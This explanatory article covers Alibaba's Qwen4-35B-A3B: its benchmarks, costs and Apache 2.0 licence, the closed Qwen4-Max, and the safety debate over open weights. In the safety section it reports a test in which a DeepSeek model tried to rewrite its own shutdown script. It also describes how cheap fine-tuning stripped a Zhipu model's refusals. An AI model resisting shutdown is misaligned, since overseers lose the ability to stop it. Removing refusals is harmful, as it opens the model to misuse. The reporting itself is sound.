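AA-Briefcase has 91 longer tasks across four work scenarios, and the model has to deliver finished files. Artificial Analysis compares models' results in pairs, judging whether each result completes the task and how good its analysis and presentation are. It then uses each model's wins and losses to calculate an Elo rating, a score also used to rank chess players. The rating measures how a model performs against the others, not the share of tasks it completed.

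APEX-Agents tests agents on investment banking, corporate law and management consulting tasks that take professionals several hours. The agent works in Google's office programs. *APEX Benchmarks*, the leaderboard run by Mercor, the company behind the test, ranks Claude Sonnet 5.5 first at 75.5% and Claude Opus 5.5 second at 73.5%. The margins of error are nearly five points, so their order is uncertain.

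HealthBench Professional tests medical reasoning. It builds on OpenAI's HealthBench, in which graders check a model's answers against criteria written by doctors. Qwen4-35B-A3B leads Flash-Next by 12.6 points, the largest advantage among the published figures. Size can't explain the lead, because Flash-Next is the larger model. The most likely cause is that the new model's training paid closer attention to professional work, as Qwen says it did.

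GPQA consists of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Flash-Next's greater size may help it on GPQA and on the hardest coding tasks, but the two models also differ in training, so comparing them can't establish that size is responsible.

### How images and video enter the model

According to the software directory TrustList, the model card describes a language model with a vision encoder. A vision encoder is a separate neural network that converts an image into vectors the language model can process alongside the vectors for words.

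Encoders of this kind usually cut the image into small squares and turn the pixels of each square into a vector. Attention layers then add information from the rest of the image to each vector. The encoder merges the vectors of neighbouring squares and converts the results to the vector length the language model uses, so that the model can process them together with the text.

Alibaba's earlier Qwen3-VL models divide images into squares of 16 × 16 pixels and merge four of them into one token, so each token covers 32 × 32 pixels. If Qwen4 does the same, a chart of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels uses 32 × 32 = 1,024 tokens. An axis label only ten pixels high would fill less than a third of a token's height, so shrinking a detailed chart to save tokens can make it unreadable.

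Qwen3-VL also merges video frames in pairs. At two frames per second and 640 × 352 pixels, each second of video takes up 20 × 11 = 220 tokens. Ten minutes would need 132,000 tokens and an hour 792,000, which would fit in Qwen4's context window. However, anything that happens between sampled frames is lost.

Two of the named tests measure visual understanding, one of charts and the other, VideoIndex, of video. The model can't generate images or video, as 自由時報 reports, but it can write code that draws them.

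On the day of the release, a reporter at 智东西 uploaded a news photograph of NVIDIA's head, Jensen Huang, surrounded by journalists, and asked for an animated GIF. The model couldn't produce a GIF, so it wrote a web page with a cartoon animation. The cartoon kept the photograph's composition, with Huang in the centre and reporters and cameras crowded around him, but simplified the people and equipment. When asked for a 3D animation of a pelican riding a bicycle, the model produced a background with convincing depth but a flat-looking bird.

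None of the eleven named tests focuses on websites, 3D models or games, the kinds of coding Qwen claims to have improved. The outside evidence is trials like these and one developer's 3D scene of trees, which he considered clearly better than Inkling 2 Mini's. A few hand-picked examples can show that the model can do such work, but not how often it succeeds.

### Independent results

Artificial Analysis combines nine tests into its Intelligence Index. In version 5.0, knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each count for a quarter:

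| Test | Tasks | Runs per task | Weight | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 91 | 1 | 15% | Complete office projects and deliver files |
| AutomationBench-AA | 657 | 1 | 5% | Operate business software |
| GDP.pdf | 100 | 5 | 5% | Answer questions about long PDF documents |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 | 3 | 15% | Change code in open-source projects |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 3 | 10% | Complete jobs on a command line |
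| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 70 | 3 | 15% | Complete scientific jobs on a command line |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 40 | 5 | 10% | Solve research-level physics problems |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 3,000 | 1 | 15% | Answer factual questions or decline |
| HLE-Diamond | 1,000 | 1 | 10% | Answer hard academic questions |

At its highest reasoning effort, Qwen4-35B-A3B scores 24.7. The next table adds scores from 박정환, 智东西 and Europa Press's *Alibaba lanza Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026).

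| Model | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 37 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 28.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 28 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 26 |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | 24.7 |
| Ling-3.2-air | 23 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 20 |
| Nanbeige4.3-33B | 20 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 20 |

Qwen4 leads the open models of similar size by about five points and beats Ling-3.2-air, which has 124 billion parameters. Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small model, is 12 points ahead, so Qwen4 is far behind the best closed models on this index. The median for comparable open models is 9, according to Le Fil IA. That score is easy to beat because the firm's size classes include many old models and some that don't reason before answering.

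智东西 reports that Qwen4 has the highest score of any model with fewer than 150 billion parameters. Flash-Next's score seems to conflict with this, since its main model has 125 billion parameters, but its n-gram table probably puts it over the limit. The table has 320 million rows. If each row has 160 numbers, in proportion to the model's greater width, the table adds about 51 billion parameters, for a total of 176 billion.

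Artificial Analysis replaced most of the index's tests with harder ones for version 5.0, so scores from older versions can't be compared with these. Its page *Qwen3.8 27B*, from before the change, gives the dense model 52 points on version 4.1.1. The same model scores 20 on version 5.0.

FrontierCode may account for much of the difference in index score between Qwen4 and Flash-Next. If the index uses the same scores as Qwen's table, their 11-point gap on FrontierCode, weighted at 15%, contributes 1.65 of the 3.8 points between them.

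### Few facts, few guesses

On AA-Omniscience, Qwen4 answered 21% of the questions correctly, one of the lowest results on the firm's list. But its non-hallucination rate was 80%, higher than those of the Claude and GPT models, according to Europa Press. This means that it declined to answer 80% of the questions it didn't get right, and gave wrong answers to the other 20%. Of the 3,000 questions, it therefore answered about 630 correctly and about 474 incorrectly, and declined about 1,896.

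The low accuracy fits the model's size, since it can store fewer facts than a large model, even with the n-gram table. For a company that supplies its own documents, the model's tendency to decline questions may matter more than this accuracy. But the test doesn't measure whether the model also declines when a supplied document lacks the answer.

This caution also raises the index score. Accuracy counts for 10% of the index and non-hallucination for 5%, so they contribute 2.1 and 4.0 points, about a quarter of Qwen4's 24.7. A model that declined every question would receive 5 points from this test, more than the 2.1 points Qwen4 would gain from doubling its accuracy to 42%. Two models with the same index score can therefore differ considerably in the work they can complete.

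### Cost and the number of tokens

In Artificial Analysis' tests, Qwen4 cost an average of $0.55 per task. Inkling 2 Mini cost $0.59, and Qwen3.8-27B cost roughly six times as much as Qwen4. Qwen's online service charges $0.06 per million input tokens and $0.36 per million output tokens. At that price, $0.55 would buy about 1.5 million output tokens. The average task uses more tokens than that in total, because part of the $0.55 pays for cheaper input tokens.

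The lower cost offers some support for Qwen's claim that completing a task has become cheaper. It doesn't show that the model needs fewer rounds or shorter reasoning, because a lower price per token would have the same effect. The dense model was also an expensive baseline, generating 160 million tokens on the old version of the index, almost four times the median for its class.

### Why results in use may differ

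A model can only write text, so agent tests need a program around it that runs its commands, returns the results and manages the history. The choice of program can affect which mistakes the model has a chance to correct. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), a coding test, therefore ranks combinations of a model and a program instead of models alone. No comparable test of Qwen4 in several programs existed in the first days after its release. A developer who uses a different program from Qwen's can't predict whether the result will be better or worse.

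Reasoning effort is another source of differences. Artificial Analysis used *xhigh*, while the default is *high*. The warning about extra retries at lower effort, which Unsloth repeats, suggests that users on the default setting may get somewhat worse results than the index score would indicate. The warning doesn't include scores for each level, so the size of the loss is unknown.

Token budgets limit home users in particular. Generating the 262,144 tokens that Qwen suggests allowing for reasoning would take about 35 minutes on an RTX 3090, at the speed InsiderLLM measured with a short context. A user who sets a smaller limit may cut the model off before it reaches an answer. The published results don't show how often Qwen4 needs such long reasoning or how quickly its scores fall as the budget shrinks. Quantization may lower its scores further.

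A model can also do well because its training data included a test's tasks or close copies of them. To prevent this, Artificial Analysis keeps the tasks of FrontierCode, AA-Briefcase and AutomationBench-AA private, while those of Terminal-Bench and GPQA are public. Qwen4 loses to Flash-Next on Terminal-Bench and GPQA but wins on AutomationBench-AA. If overlap with training data explained Qwen4's results, it should do better against Flash-Next on the public tests than on the private ones. This is weak evidence against a large effect, because there are few tests and Flash-Next may have seen the same material.

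Real-SWE is a harder test because it uses private company code. Specific Labs licensed the code from companies and set ten tasks, such as correcting a billing system. Neither the code nor the solutions are on the public internet. The best of the eight combinations tested, Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, solved 38.8%. Qwen4 wasn't tested, and its result would be hard to predict from its DeepSWE score of 61.8 because the tasks differ.

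Chance affects a score most when a test has few tasks. At the recommended temperature, the same model can solve a task in one run and fail it in the next. More runs reduce this variation, but they don't remove the uncertainty that comes from testing on few tasks. The model solved 14 of 66 tasks, so its success rate on similar tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 33%.

According to 박정환, the Hugging Face launch post describes a small experiment in which Qwen4 was trained to sort security alerts and tested on twelve tasks it hadn't seen. The original model solved four tasks, then six after 50 training updates and three after 100. A model that solves a third of such tasks on average would solve six or more out of twelve about 18% of the time, so the rise from four to six could easily be luck.

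In Qwen's table, Flash-Next leads by 11 points on FrontierCode. That lead is probably real, because with 132 tasks the margin of error for the difference between two models is at most about ten points. On DeepSWE, Qwen4 leads by 3.1 points. If the two results varied independently, a test would need about 1,900 tasks to distinguish a lead that small from chance. Fewer tasks are needed when both models are given the same ones, but the DeepSWE scores are still better treated as a near tie.

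## Open weights and the closed Qwen4-Max

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, the largest Qwen4 model, as an online service only. Eighteen days later it published Qwen4-35B-A3B. The smaller model doesn't meet the best-known definition of open-source AI, and that limits what outsiders can find out about it. The company and most news reports still call it "open source".

### Open source, open weights and paid access

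The Open Source Initiative (OSI), an American non-profit that approves software licences, published its definition of open-source AI in October 2024. Under this definition, anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose, study how it works, change it and share it. The developer therefore has to publish the weights, the complete code used to train and run the model, and a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer doesn't have to publish the data itself, because some data, such as medical records, can't lawfully be shared. Some open-source advocates consider this exception too generous.

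An open-weight release includes the weights and enough code to run the model. With paid access, the model stays on the provider's computers. The user's program sends it text or images through an interface, usually called an API, and gets text back.

| | Open source (OSI) | Open weights | Paid access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can users run the model on their own machines? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can they change the weights? | Yes | Yes | Only if the provider sells this as a service |
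| Can they see how the developer trained it? | Yes | Only what the developer chooses to publish | Only what the developer chooses to publish |
| Can they keep using the same version? | Yes | Yes | Until the provider retires it |
| Example | OLMo, from the American institute Ai2 | Qwen4-35B-A3B | Qwen4-Max |

Alibaba withheld the training data and training code of Qwen4-35B-A3B, so outsiders can't search the data for benchmark questions or copyrighted books, or repeat the training to find out which change produced which improvement. Alibaba has explained the design much more fully than the data, in a technical report on the August preview that describes the architecture and many of the experiments behind it.

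### What Apache 2.0 permits and requires

The OSI approves Apache 2.0 as an open-source licence, but the licence covers only the files a developer publishes. It does not require Alibaba to release the code and data used to produce them.

Apache 2.0 lets anyone run, copy, change and sell the model without paying Alibaba. It doesn't limit the number of users or ban any uses. A company can build the model into a closed product, or publish a modified version under different terms. The licence also covers any of Alibaba's patents that the published files would otherwise infringe. A user who sues anyone claiming that the model itself infringes a patent loses that protection.

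Anyone who distributes the model's files has to include a copy of the licence, mark any files they changed, and keep the copyright and attribution notices. These duties don't apply to a company that runs the model for its own staff or to a cloud provider that sells access to it, even in competition with Alibaba, because neither distributes the files.

The licence gives no right to use Alibaba's trademarks, except to describe where the model came from, and the model comes with no warranty. The licence is also irrevocable, so people who already have Qwen4-35B-A3B could go on using and sharing it even if Alibaba took the files down or chose stricter terms for its next model. Courts have not settled whether copyright protects weights, because a training process produces them rather than a human author, but the question hardly matters to users under terms this loose.

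### Training the model further

A user who has the weights can continue the training. LoRA, the method that trains small additional matrices, keeps the cost down by leaving the original weights frozen. If *W* is a table with 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, the software adds the product of two thin tables:

*W′* = *W* + *BA*

Here *B* has 2,048 rows and, for example, 16 columns, and *A* has 16 rows and 2,048 columns. Their product is the same size as *W*, but training sets only 2 × 2,048 × 16 = 65,536 numbers instead of about 4.2 million. All such pairs make up an adapter, a small file that a user can load on top of the original model or remove.

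The software still needs the original weights during training. It runs each example through the whole model and traces the error back to work out how *A* and *B* should change. Nobody can do this with only the text that an online service returns. Some providers of closed models sell fine-tuning, but they choose the method and keep the resulting model on their own machines.

The launch post by merve and Yakefu describes a security-alert trial that used an adapter. Qwen4-35B-A3B passed four of the twelve test tasks before training, six after 50 updates and only three after 100. Security teams have good reason to keep such alerts on their own machines, because the alerts can reveal weaknesses in a company's systems.

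The drop from six to three could mean that the adapter had begun to fit the training examples too closely. It could also be chance, since a model that passes a third of such tasks on average would pass three or fewer out of twelve about 39% of the time. Picking the best of several versions by their scores on the same twelve tasks, as a team might do with the version from update 50, makes the winner look better than it is. If neither version had improved on the original, the better of the two would still have passed six or more about 32% of the time. Reliably detecting a rise in the pass rate from a third to a half would take roughly 130 tasks for each version. The trial therefore demonstrates the procedure but provides little evidence that it worked.

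Starting a fine-tuning run takes little expertise. The model's Hugging Face page includes an instruction that users can paste into a coding agent, which asks for a dataset and fine-tunes the model on rented machines.

The evidence is better for the dense Qwen3.8-27B. Hugging Face, quoted in らぼまる's *Hugging Face、Qwen3.8-27Bハーネス別LoRAアダプター公開* (2026), says it trained a separate adapter for each of three programs that run agents. With one of these programs, pi, the adapter raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 39% to 55% and cut average tokens per task from 2,900 to 1,500.

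The company RadixArk went further and retrained the same model on 1,200 selected tasks, which took 144 H200 processors 18 days, or about 62,000 processor-hours. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour that comes to under $200,000. RadixArk's *DaisyRose-27B* (2026) gives these scores:

| Test | Qwen3.8-27B | DaisyRose-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 5.6 | 12.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 73.0 | 75.5 |
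| DeepSWE v1.1 | 42.2 | 46.2 |
| SWE Bench Pro v2 | 91.3 | 94.7 |
| HLE, text questions only | 33.9 | 34.3 |
| IFBench | 79.5 | 82.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 89.2 | 90.7 |

The unchanged model scores 73.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in RadixArk's test but 39% in pi. RadixArk presumably used a different program and allowed much longer reasoning. Hugging Face's adapter therefore seems to have taught the model to work in pi, which it had handled badly, without raising its best performance in other programs.

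RadixArk more than doubled the score on Terminal-Bench 4.1, but most of its other gains were small. Sixteen days later Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B, which scored 21.2 on that test and 61.8 on DeepSWE. The test conditions may differ, but an outside firm that improves an open model evidently can't count on staying ahead of the next official release for long.

### Qwen4-Max

Alibaba opened a preview of Qwen4-Max on 11 November 2026. It offered the preview to developers through its Token Plan subscription, and also in the Qwen app and three other Alibaba products, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-Max preview with a million-token context window* (2026). Alibaba released the model generally on 16 November through the QwenCloud API.

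The flagship has the same architecture as the small model, including the n-gram lookup in the second layer and the multi-token prediction module. The prices and the DeepSWE score for Qwen4-Max in the table below come from *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026).

| | Qwen4-35B-A3B | Qwen4-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters in the main model | 35 billion | 2.4 trillion |
| Active parameters | 3.8 billion | 71 billion |
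| Parameters in the n-gram table | 20.5 billion | 328 billion |
| Context window in tokens | about a million | about a million |
| Price per million input tokens | $0.06 | $1.50 |
| Price per million output tokens | $0.36 | $4.50 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 61.8 | 75.7 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 24.7 | 43 |

Qwen4-Max has 19 times as many active parameters as the small model. Its input tokens cost 25 times as much and its output tokens 12.5 times as much, so prices are roughly proportional to computation.

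Alibaba published results on 16 benchmarks. By 박정환's count in his write-up of the flagship's launch, Qwen4-Max came first on four, and Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra or Kimi K3.1 led on the other twelve. Qwen4-Max leads Opus 5.5 by only 1.5 points on DeepSWE. On Terminal-Bench 4.0 it scored 48.5, well behind Opus 5.5 at 59.6 and Kimi K3.1 at 67.2. These figures support calling Qwen4-Max one of the best models for some kinds of work, but not the best overall.

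Qwen4-Max compares more favourably with its predecessor, Qwen3.8-Max. Both have 2.4 trillion parameters in the main model, but Qwen4-Max uses 71 billion per token instead of 95 billion. Alibaba compared the two before their assistant training, using bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode one byte of text using the model's predictions. Better predictions give a lower number. On texts that test knowledge, the figure fell from 0.560 to 0.486. Across four subject areas, the reductions ranged from about 5% to 13%. Alibaba ran these tests itself on its own texts.

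### Where the saving per task comes from

On Work360, Alibaba's internal test of office work, the average cost of a task fell 62%, from $4.43 with Qwen3.8-Max to $1.67 with Qwen4-Max. The new model used 24–35% fewer tokens, and Alibaba also cut its prices.

If the number of tokens had fallen by 35% at the old prices, a task would have cost 0.65 × $4.43 = $2.88. Getting from there to $1.67 takes a further cut of 42% in the average price per token. With a 24% saving in tokens, the average price would have to fall by half. The price cuts therefore contributed more than the shorter work did. This fits the new price list, in which ordinary input costs 25% less and cached input 70% less. (Cached input is the repeated text that makes up most of what an agent sends.)

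The saving is smaller in yuan. TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026) reports that the cost per task fell 58%, from 26.58 to 11.16 yuan. Dividing the yuan figures by the dollar figures gives 6.0 yuan to the dollar for the old model and 6.7 for the new one. The exchange rate can't explain this difference if Alibaba priced both models on the same day, so Alibaba probably cut its dollar prices more than its yuan prices.

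The token savings depend on the kind of work. Deutscher reports that they reached 49% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, so coding agents may save more than office users, although Alibaba hasn't published a cost per task for coding agents.

### The release history of the Max models

Stan's article contrasts the closed weights of Qwen4-Max with "earlier Qwen flagships". For models with Max in their name, only one earlier release fits that description:

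| Model | Release | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Max | January 2025 | Closed |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | Closed |
| Qwen3.8-Max | August 2026 | Public |
| Qwen4-Max | November 2026 | Closed |

Qwen3.8-Max was the first Max model with public weights, as 박정환 notes. They are on Hugging Face as Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. After this one exception, Alibaba went back to keeping Max weights closed with Qwen4-Max.

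The plural is easier to defend if "flagship" is read more broadly. In April 2025 Alibaba used the word for Qwen3-235B-A22B, the largest Qwen3 model at launch, and published its weights. Five months later it released the larger Qwen3-Max only as a service. For most of this period, Alibaba released strong open models and kept a stronger one closed, much as it is doing now.

Alibaba hasn't ruled out publishing the weights of Qwen4-Max later. In its launch announcement, it promised smaller open models "of the same lineage", without giving sizes or dates, but made no commitment about Max. 智东西 reports that many developers had hoped for a 27-billion-parameter Qwen4 to succeed the popular dense model, but Alibaba started with the mixture-of-experts model.

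### Why Alibaba may have kept it closed

Alibaba doesn't appear to have explained why it kept Qwen4-Max closed. It has announced where customers can buy access to the model, what it did to make the model safer, and that smaller models will be open. The explanations below are inferences from the company's business and releases.

**Cloud revenue.** Customers who can get Qwen4-Max only from Alibaba have to pay Alibaba for every token. Their usage may also help T-Head, Alibaba's chip unit, which disclosed plans for a Hong Kong stock listing on the day the preview opened. Investors would want to see that T-Head's chips are in steady use. Alibaba already serves Qwen4-35B-A3B on T-Head's Zhenwu chips, according to *阿里开源 Qwen4-35B-A3B 平头哥真武芯片提供大规模推理服务* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 东方财富网.

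However, if Alibaba closed the model to charge more, it hasn't raised the price yet. Qwen4-Max costs $1.50 per million input tokens, compared with $2.00 for Qwen3.8-Max, which anyone could download. The 25% cut matches the reduction in active parameters, so Alibaba may simply be passing on a lower running cost. Rival flagships also limit what it can charge. A wish for more customers explains the prices better than a wish for higher margins.

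**Competitors hosting the weights.** Under a licence like Apache 2.0, another cloud company could sell access to Qwen4-Max without having paid to train it. Few others could run the model. Even at 4.5 bits per parameter, the main model takes up 1.35 TB, about the memory of ten H200 processors, not counting the cache or the n-gram table. Most organisations with that much hardware are Alibaba's cloud rivals or big companies it would like as customers. Alibaba gives up less by releasing the small model, because a hobbyist with a single graphics card would not have paid it much anyway.

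This seems the most convincing of the commercial explanations, but Alibaba could have published the weights under a licence that forbids others to sell access, and researchers and private users would still have benefited. Enforcing such a licence abroad might have been difficult, however.

The cost of training Qwen4-Max gives Alibaba a reason to want revenue before giving the model away, but it can't explain why the policy changed between August and November. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter for every token of text, so Qwen4-Max would take 19 times as much computation as Qwen4-35B-A3B for the same amount of text. By the same rule, Qwen3.8-Max needed a third more computation per token than Qwen4-Max, and Alibaba published it. Other companies also publish models of this size. らぼまる lists MiniMax M4, with 2.74 trillion parameters, among the open models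 of early December.

Safety would be a legitimate reason to withhold Qwen4-Max's weights, since a closed model is easier to monitor and correct than one that people have downloaded. Alibaba described safeguards against misuse at the launch, but there is no sign that it gave safety as its reason.

Alibaba also had to consider revenue, hosting and cost in August, so something else must have changed its decision. It may have seen other providers take customers by offering Qwen3.8-Max, or it may consider Qwen4-Max good enough to sell without the publicity that open weights bring. The release of Qwen3.8-Max may also have been an exception, since Alibaba had kept the earlier Max models closed. The public evidence doesn't clearly favour any of these explanations.

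### Do small open models help to sell the paid one?

Alibaba could profit from the small model even if nobody paid for it directly. A developer can try Qwen4-35B-A3B for free, learn how it responds to instructions, and build a product around it. If the work gets too hard or the users too many for local hardware, Alibaba's paid service is a natural next step. Alibaba uses the model card to advertise a hosted version of the small model with "more production features", such as built-in tools.

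Alibaba also benefits because Qwen4-Max shares the small model's architecture. Outside engineers write and test software for Gated DeltaNet and Qwen Sparse Attention so that people can run the small model, and researchers look for weaknesses in the design. Alibaba can apply much of what they find to Qwen4-Max. Experiments like RadixArk's, which others pay for, also show the company which kinds of further training work.

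Alibaba also published a plugin alongside Qwen4-Max that lets an agent deliver a first draft quickly and improve it as the user comments. Giving away a tool that makes the paid model more useful is a simpler form of the same strategy, although the small model, unlike the plugin, can replace Qwen4-Max for some customers.

Suppose a company sends a billion input tokens a month to Qwen4-Max and gets 100 million output tokens back. It pays $1,500 for input and $450 for output, a total of $1,950. On Alibaba's hosted small model, the same traffic would cost $60 for input and $36 for output, a total of $96. If the small model can handle 80% of the company's work and the company moves that share to it, the monthly bill falls to about $467. Alibaba would then need more than four such customers to earn what it used to earn from one, or five if they ran the small model on their own machines. The 80%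 is a made-up figure, but the 14-point gap on DeepSWE suggests that many coding tasks don't require the flagship.

That calculation assumes the customer would otherwise have stayed with Qwen4-Max. But the customer could also have moved its easy work to another company's open model, such as Inkling 2 Mini, and Alibaba would have lost the revenue anyway. Because many small models are already free, Alibaba would protect little revenue by withholding its own. This is probably the best answer to the worry about lost sales, and it gets stronger as rival models improve.

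A harder objection is that users of the small model may never move to the large one. Some companies download weights because they don't want to send their data to Alibaba or any other outside provider, so they are unlikely customers for a service that requires it. Users who do want a hosted flagship can easily choose another, because most providers accept requests in much the same format. A developer who outgrows Qwen4-35B-A3B can test Claude Opus 5.5 or Kimi K3.1 on the same afternoon as Qwen4-Max. Developers' familiarity with how Qwen models behave gives Alibaba only a modest advantage.

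Alibaba could settle much of this by publishing how many QwenCloud customers started with an open Qwen model and how much they now spend. Without those figures, the best available clue is what it releases next. The largest open model with the Qwen4 architecture is still the August preview, which has 125 billion parameters, a twentieth of the size of Qwen4-Max. If Alibaba's main concern is other companies selling access to its models, it will probably hesitate to release a much larger open model, because such a model would run mostly in data centres and compete with Qwen4-Max for the same customers.

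## The dispute over the safety and security of downloadable weights

People object to releases like Qwen4-35B-A3B for two separate reasons. Anyone, including criminals, can download the weights, and the developer can't stop them. The developer is also Chinese, which worries some American politicians even when the user is a company with honest aims.

### The case for caution

The argument against publishing weights has four premises:

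1. Nobody can recall weights once they are public.
2. The developer can't see what people do with them.
3. Users can train away the model's built-in refusals.
4. The model adds enough capability for this to matter.

If all four hold for a model, its developer should keep the weights private, or at least test them thoroughly before release.

Supporters of open weights generally accept that nobody can recall weights once they are released. In July 2026, 32 companies and industry groups, including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI, issued a joint statement in favour of open weights. The signatories conceded that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). If someone finds a dangerous ability in Qwen4-35B-A3B next year, Alibaba can publish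 a safer version but can't delete the old one. The signatories reply that closed models carry risks too, because a few providers become single points of failure. That is a reason to want some open models, but it doesn't make any particular release safe. Because a release can't be undone, developers have good reason to test more before publishing.

A company that hosts a model can log requests, filter them and close accounts. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that in a test by the safety organisation Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them. People who download weights don't get those filters. Hosts' monitoring makes misuse harder, but determined users can evade it for a while. In a report of 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee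 and House Select Committee on China (2026) cite federal findings that Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest outputs from closed American models.

Refusals offer little protection once the weights are public. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and further training can undo this. The House report gives the example of a model from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) whose refusal rate fell from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is harder to undo, because a user then has to supply the missing knowledge. It works less well for cybersecurity, where much of what helps a programmer fix a flaw also helps an attacker exploit it.

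### How much danger does a model of this size add?

The fourth premise concerns marginal risk, the harm that occurs with a release minus the harm that would have occurred anyway. Suppose *N* people a year try to misuse AI for some purpose, and each succeeds with probability *p*. If the release changes these figures to *N′* and *p′*, then:

added successes = *N′p′* − *Np*

If a stronger open model already exists, attackers can use that one, so *p′* should hardly exceed *p*. But a model that is cheaper or easier to run can still attract more attempts. In a hypothetical case with a 1% success rate, increasing attempts from 1,000 to 1,200 would increase successes from ten to twelve.

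Stronger open models were already available when Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B. In September, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits on its own, at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, a closed American model. The US standards agency NIST called Zhipu's model the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max had been public since August. Renting the ten or so H200 processors it needs would cost around $30 an hour at the rate assumed earlier, which a group capable of a serious attack could probably afford.

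The comparison is less reassuring among models that fit on one consumer graphics card. Qwen4-35B-A3B scored almost four times as high on Terminal-Bench 4.1 as the dense Qwen3.8-27B. The test conditions may differ, and the tasks are ordinary command-line jobs, but the result suggests a large gain in what people can do privately on cheap hardware. The gain isn't necessary for simple scams, since older small models can already write convincing messages. The added risk is most plausible for moderately difficult agent work that an attacker wants to repeat many times without leaving records at a hosting company.

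The premise is therefore weak for the most serious attacks and somewhat stronger for cheap, private ones. No published test measures either kind of added risk for Qwen4-35B-A3B, and there is less evidence on biology and chemistry than on cybersecurity.

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, applies similar reasoning to countries. In Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, he doubts that restricting American developers would keep comparable capabilities from malicious people elsewhere once capable models are freely available. But every developer can make this argument, so the least cautious one sets the standard for the others. Small increases can also accumulate without any single release looking alarming. If each of 15 releases raised the best publicly available capability by 5%, together they would roughly double it.

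### What Alibaba has published on safety

Most of the safety measures Alibaba has announced for Qwen4 concern Qwen4-Max, the closed flagship. Stan reports that the company removed training data meant to improve attack skills but kept data for defensive work, such as finding and fixing software flaws. It also added safety training to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

Radar Digital's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with 2.4 trillion parameters* (2026) reports two results that Alibaba gave Reuters. Qwen4-Max scored 14.7% on a test of writing secure code, up from 8% for the previous model. This is still low, but the test measures flaws in the code the model writes, not whether the model helps attackers. Alibaba also said that, in its own tests, Qwen4-Max did not appear to make dangerous tasks much easier for users. Reuters did not verify either result.

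If the second finding is right, it probably applies to Qwen4-35B-A3B too, since that model scores well below the flagship, Qwen4-Max. That inference holds only if Alibaba tested Qwen4-Max without its online service's filters and gave both models similar safety training. The finding would also weaken any claim that Alibaba had to keep Qwen4-Max closed for safety.

There is little public evidence about the small model itself. Faisal's account of the release covers the licence, file formats and missing training data but mentions no safety evaluation, and none of the eleven named benchmarks measures resistance to misuse. It is unclear from these accounts whether the model card contains a safety evaluation, or whether Alibaba filtered the small model's training data in the same way. Filtering matters more for an open model than for a closed one because it affects the weights themselves.

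Publishing no safety results would be normal for a Chinese developer. Radar Digital cites a SemiAnalysis survey of 857 releases by nine Chinese companies between 2021 and September 2026. The survey found public safety results for 31 releases (3.6%), and only nine had them by release day. It counted only published results, so the companies may have run many more tests internally.

### DeepSeek's conditions for its strongest weights

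On 3 December 2026, a day before Alibaba's release, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on serious risks. It covers four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, which includes a model copying or improving itself. In each area DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading closed ones. 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, sets out the three resulting tiers:

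| Tier | Risk compared with other models | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard procedures |
| L2 | At or above that model, but below the leading closed ones | Red-line analysis, measures to reduce the risk, tests without external filters, consideration of a phased release, and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | Red-line analysis that documents a safety margin |

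A red line is a level of danger the company considers unacceptable. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) stresses that the tiers depend on each risk area, regardless of the model's overall benchmark rank. A model with mediocre average scores could therefore reach L3 in biology alone.

DeepSeek approves online service and downloadable weights separately. Before it publishes weights, it tests the model without the service's filters, since a downloader won't have them. The ethics committee has at least seven members, and the teams that evaluate safety must be independent of those that manage releases. The company also weighs the benefits of a release, such as letting defenders run a model on their own machines. Its risk estimates must cover both the marginal and cumulative contributions of a release, because many small increases in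 risk can add up.

Alibaba has announced no comparable rule. In the Qwen4 family, it has so far published a small model and withheld the largest. Size is a poor measure of danger, though it is easy to check and roughly tracks capability. A small model trained on specialised biological data could be riskier than a much larger general one. Small models are also improving, and Qwen4-35B-A3B already outscores some much larger ones.

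DeepSeek's rule is closer to what matters for safety but harder for outsiders to check. According to ChinaTechNews, it relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, and DeepSeek hasn't promised to publish its full analysis for top-tier models. Its lowest threshold also moves each time any company releases a more dangerous open model, so a DeepSeek model that would have needed special approval can then fall into L1.

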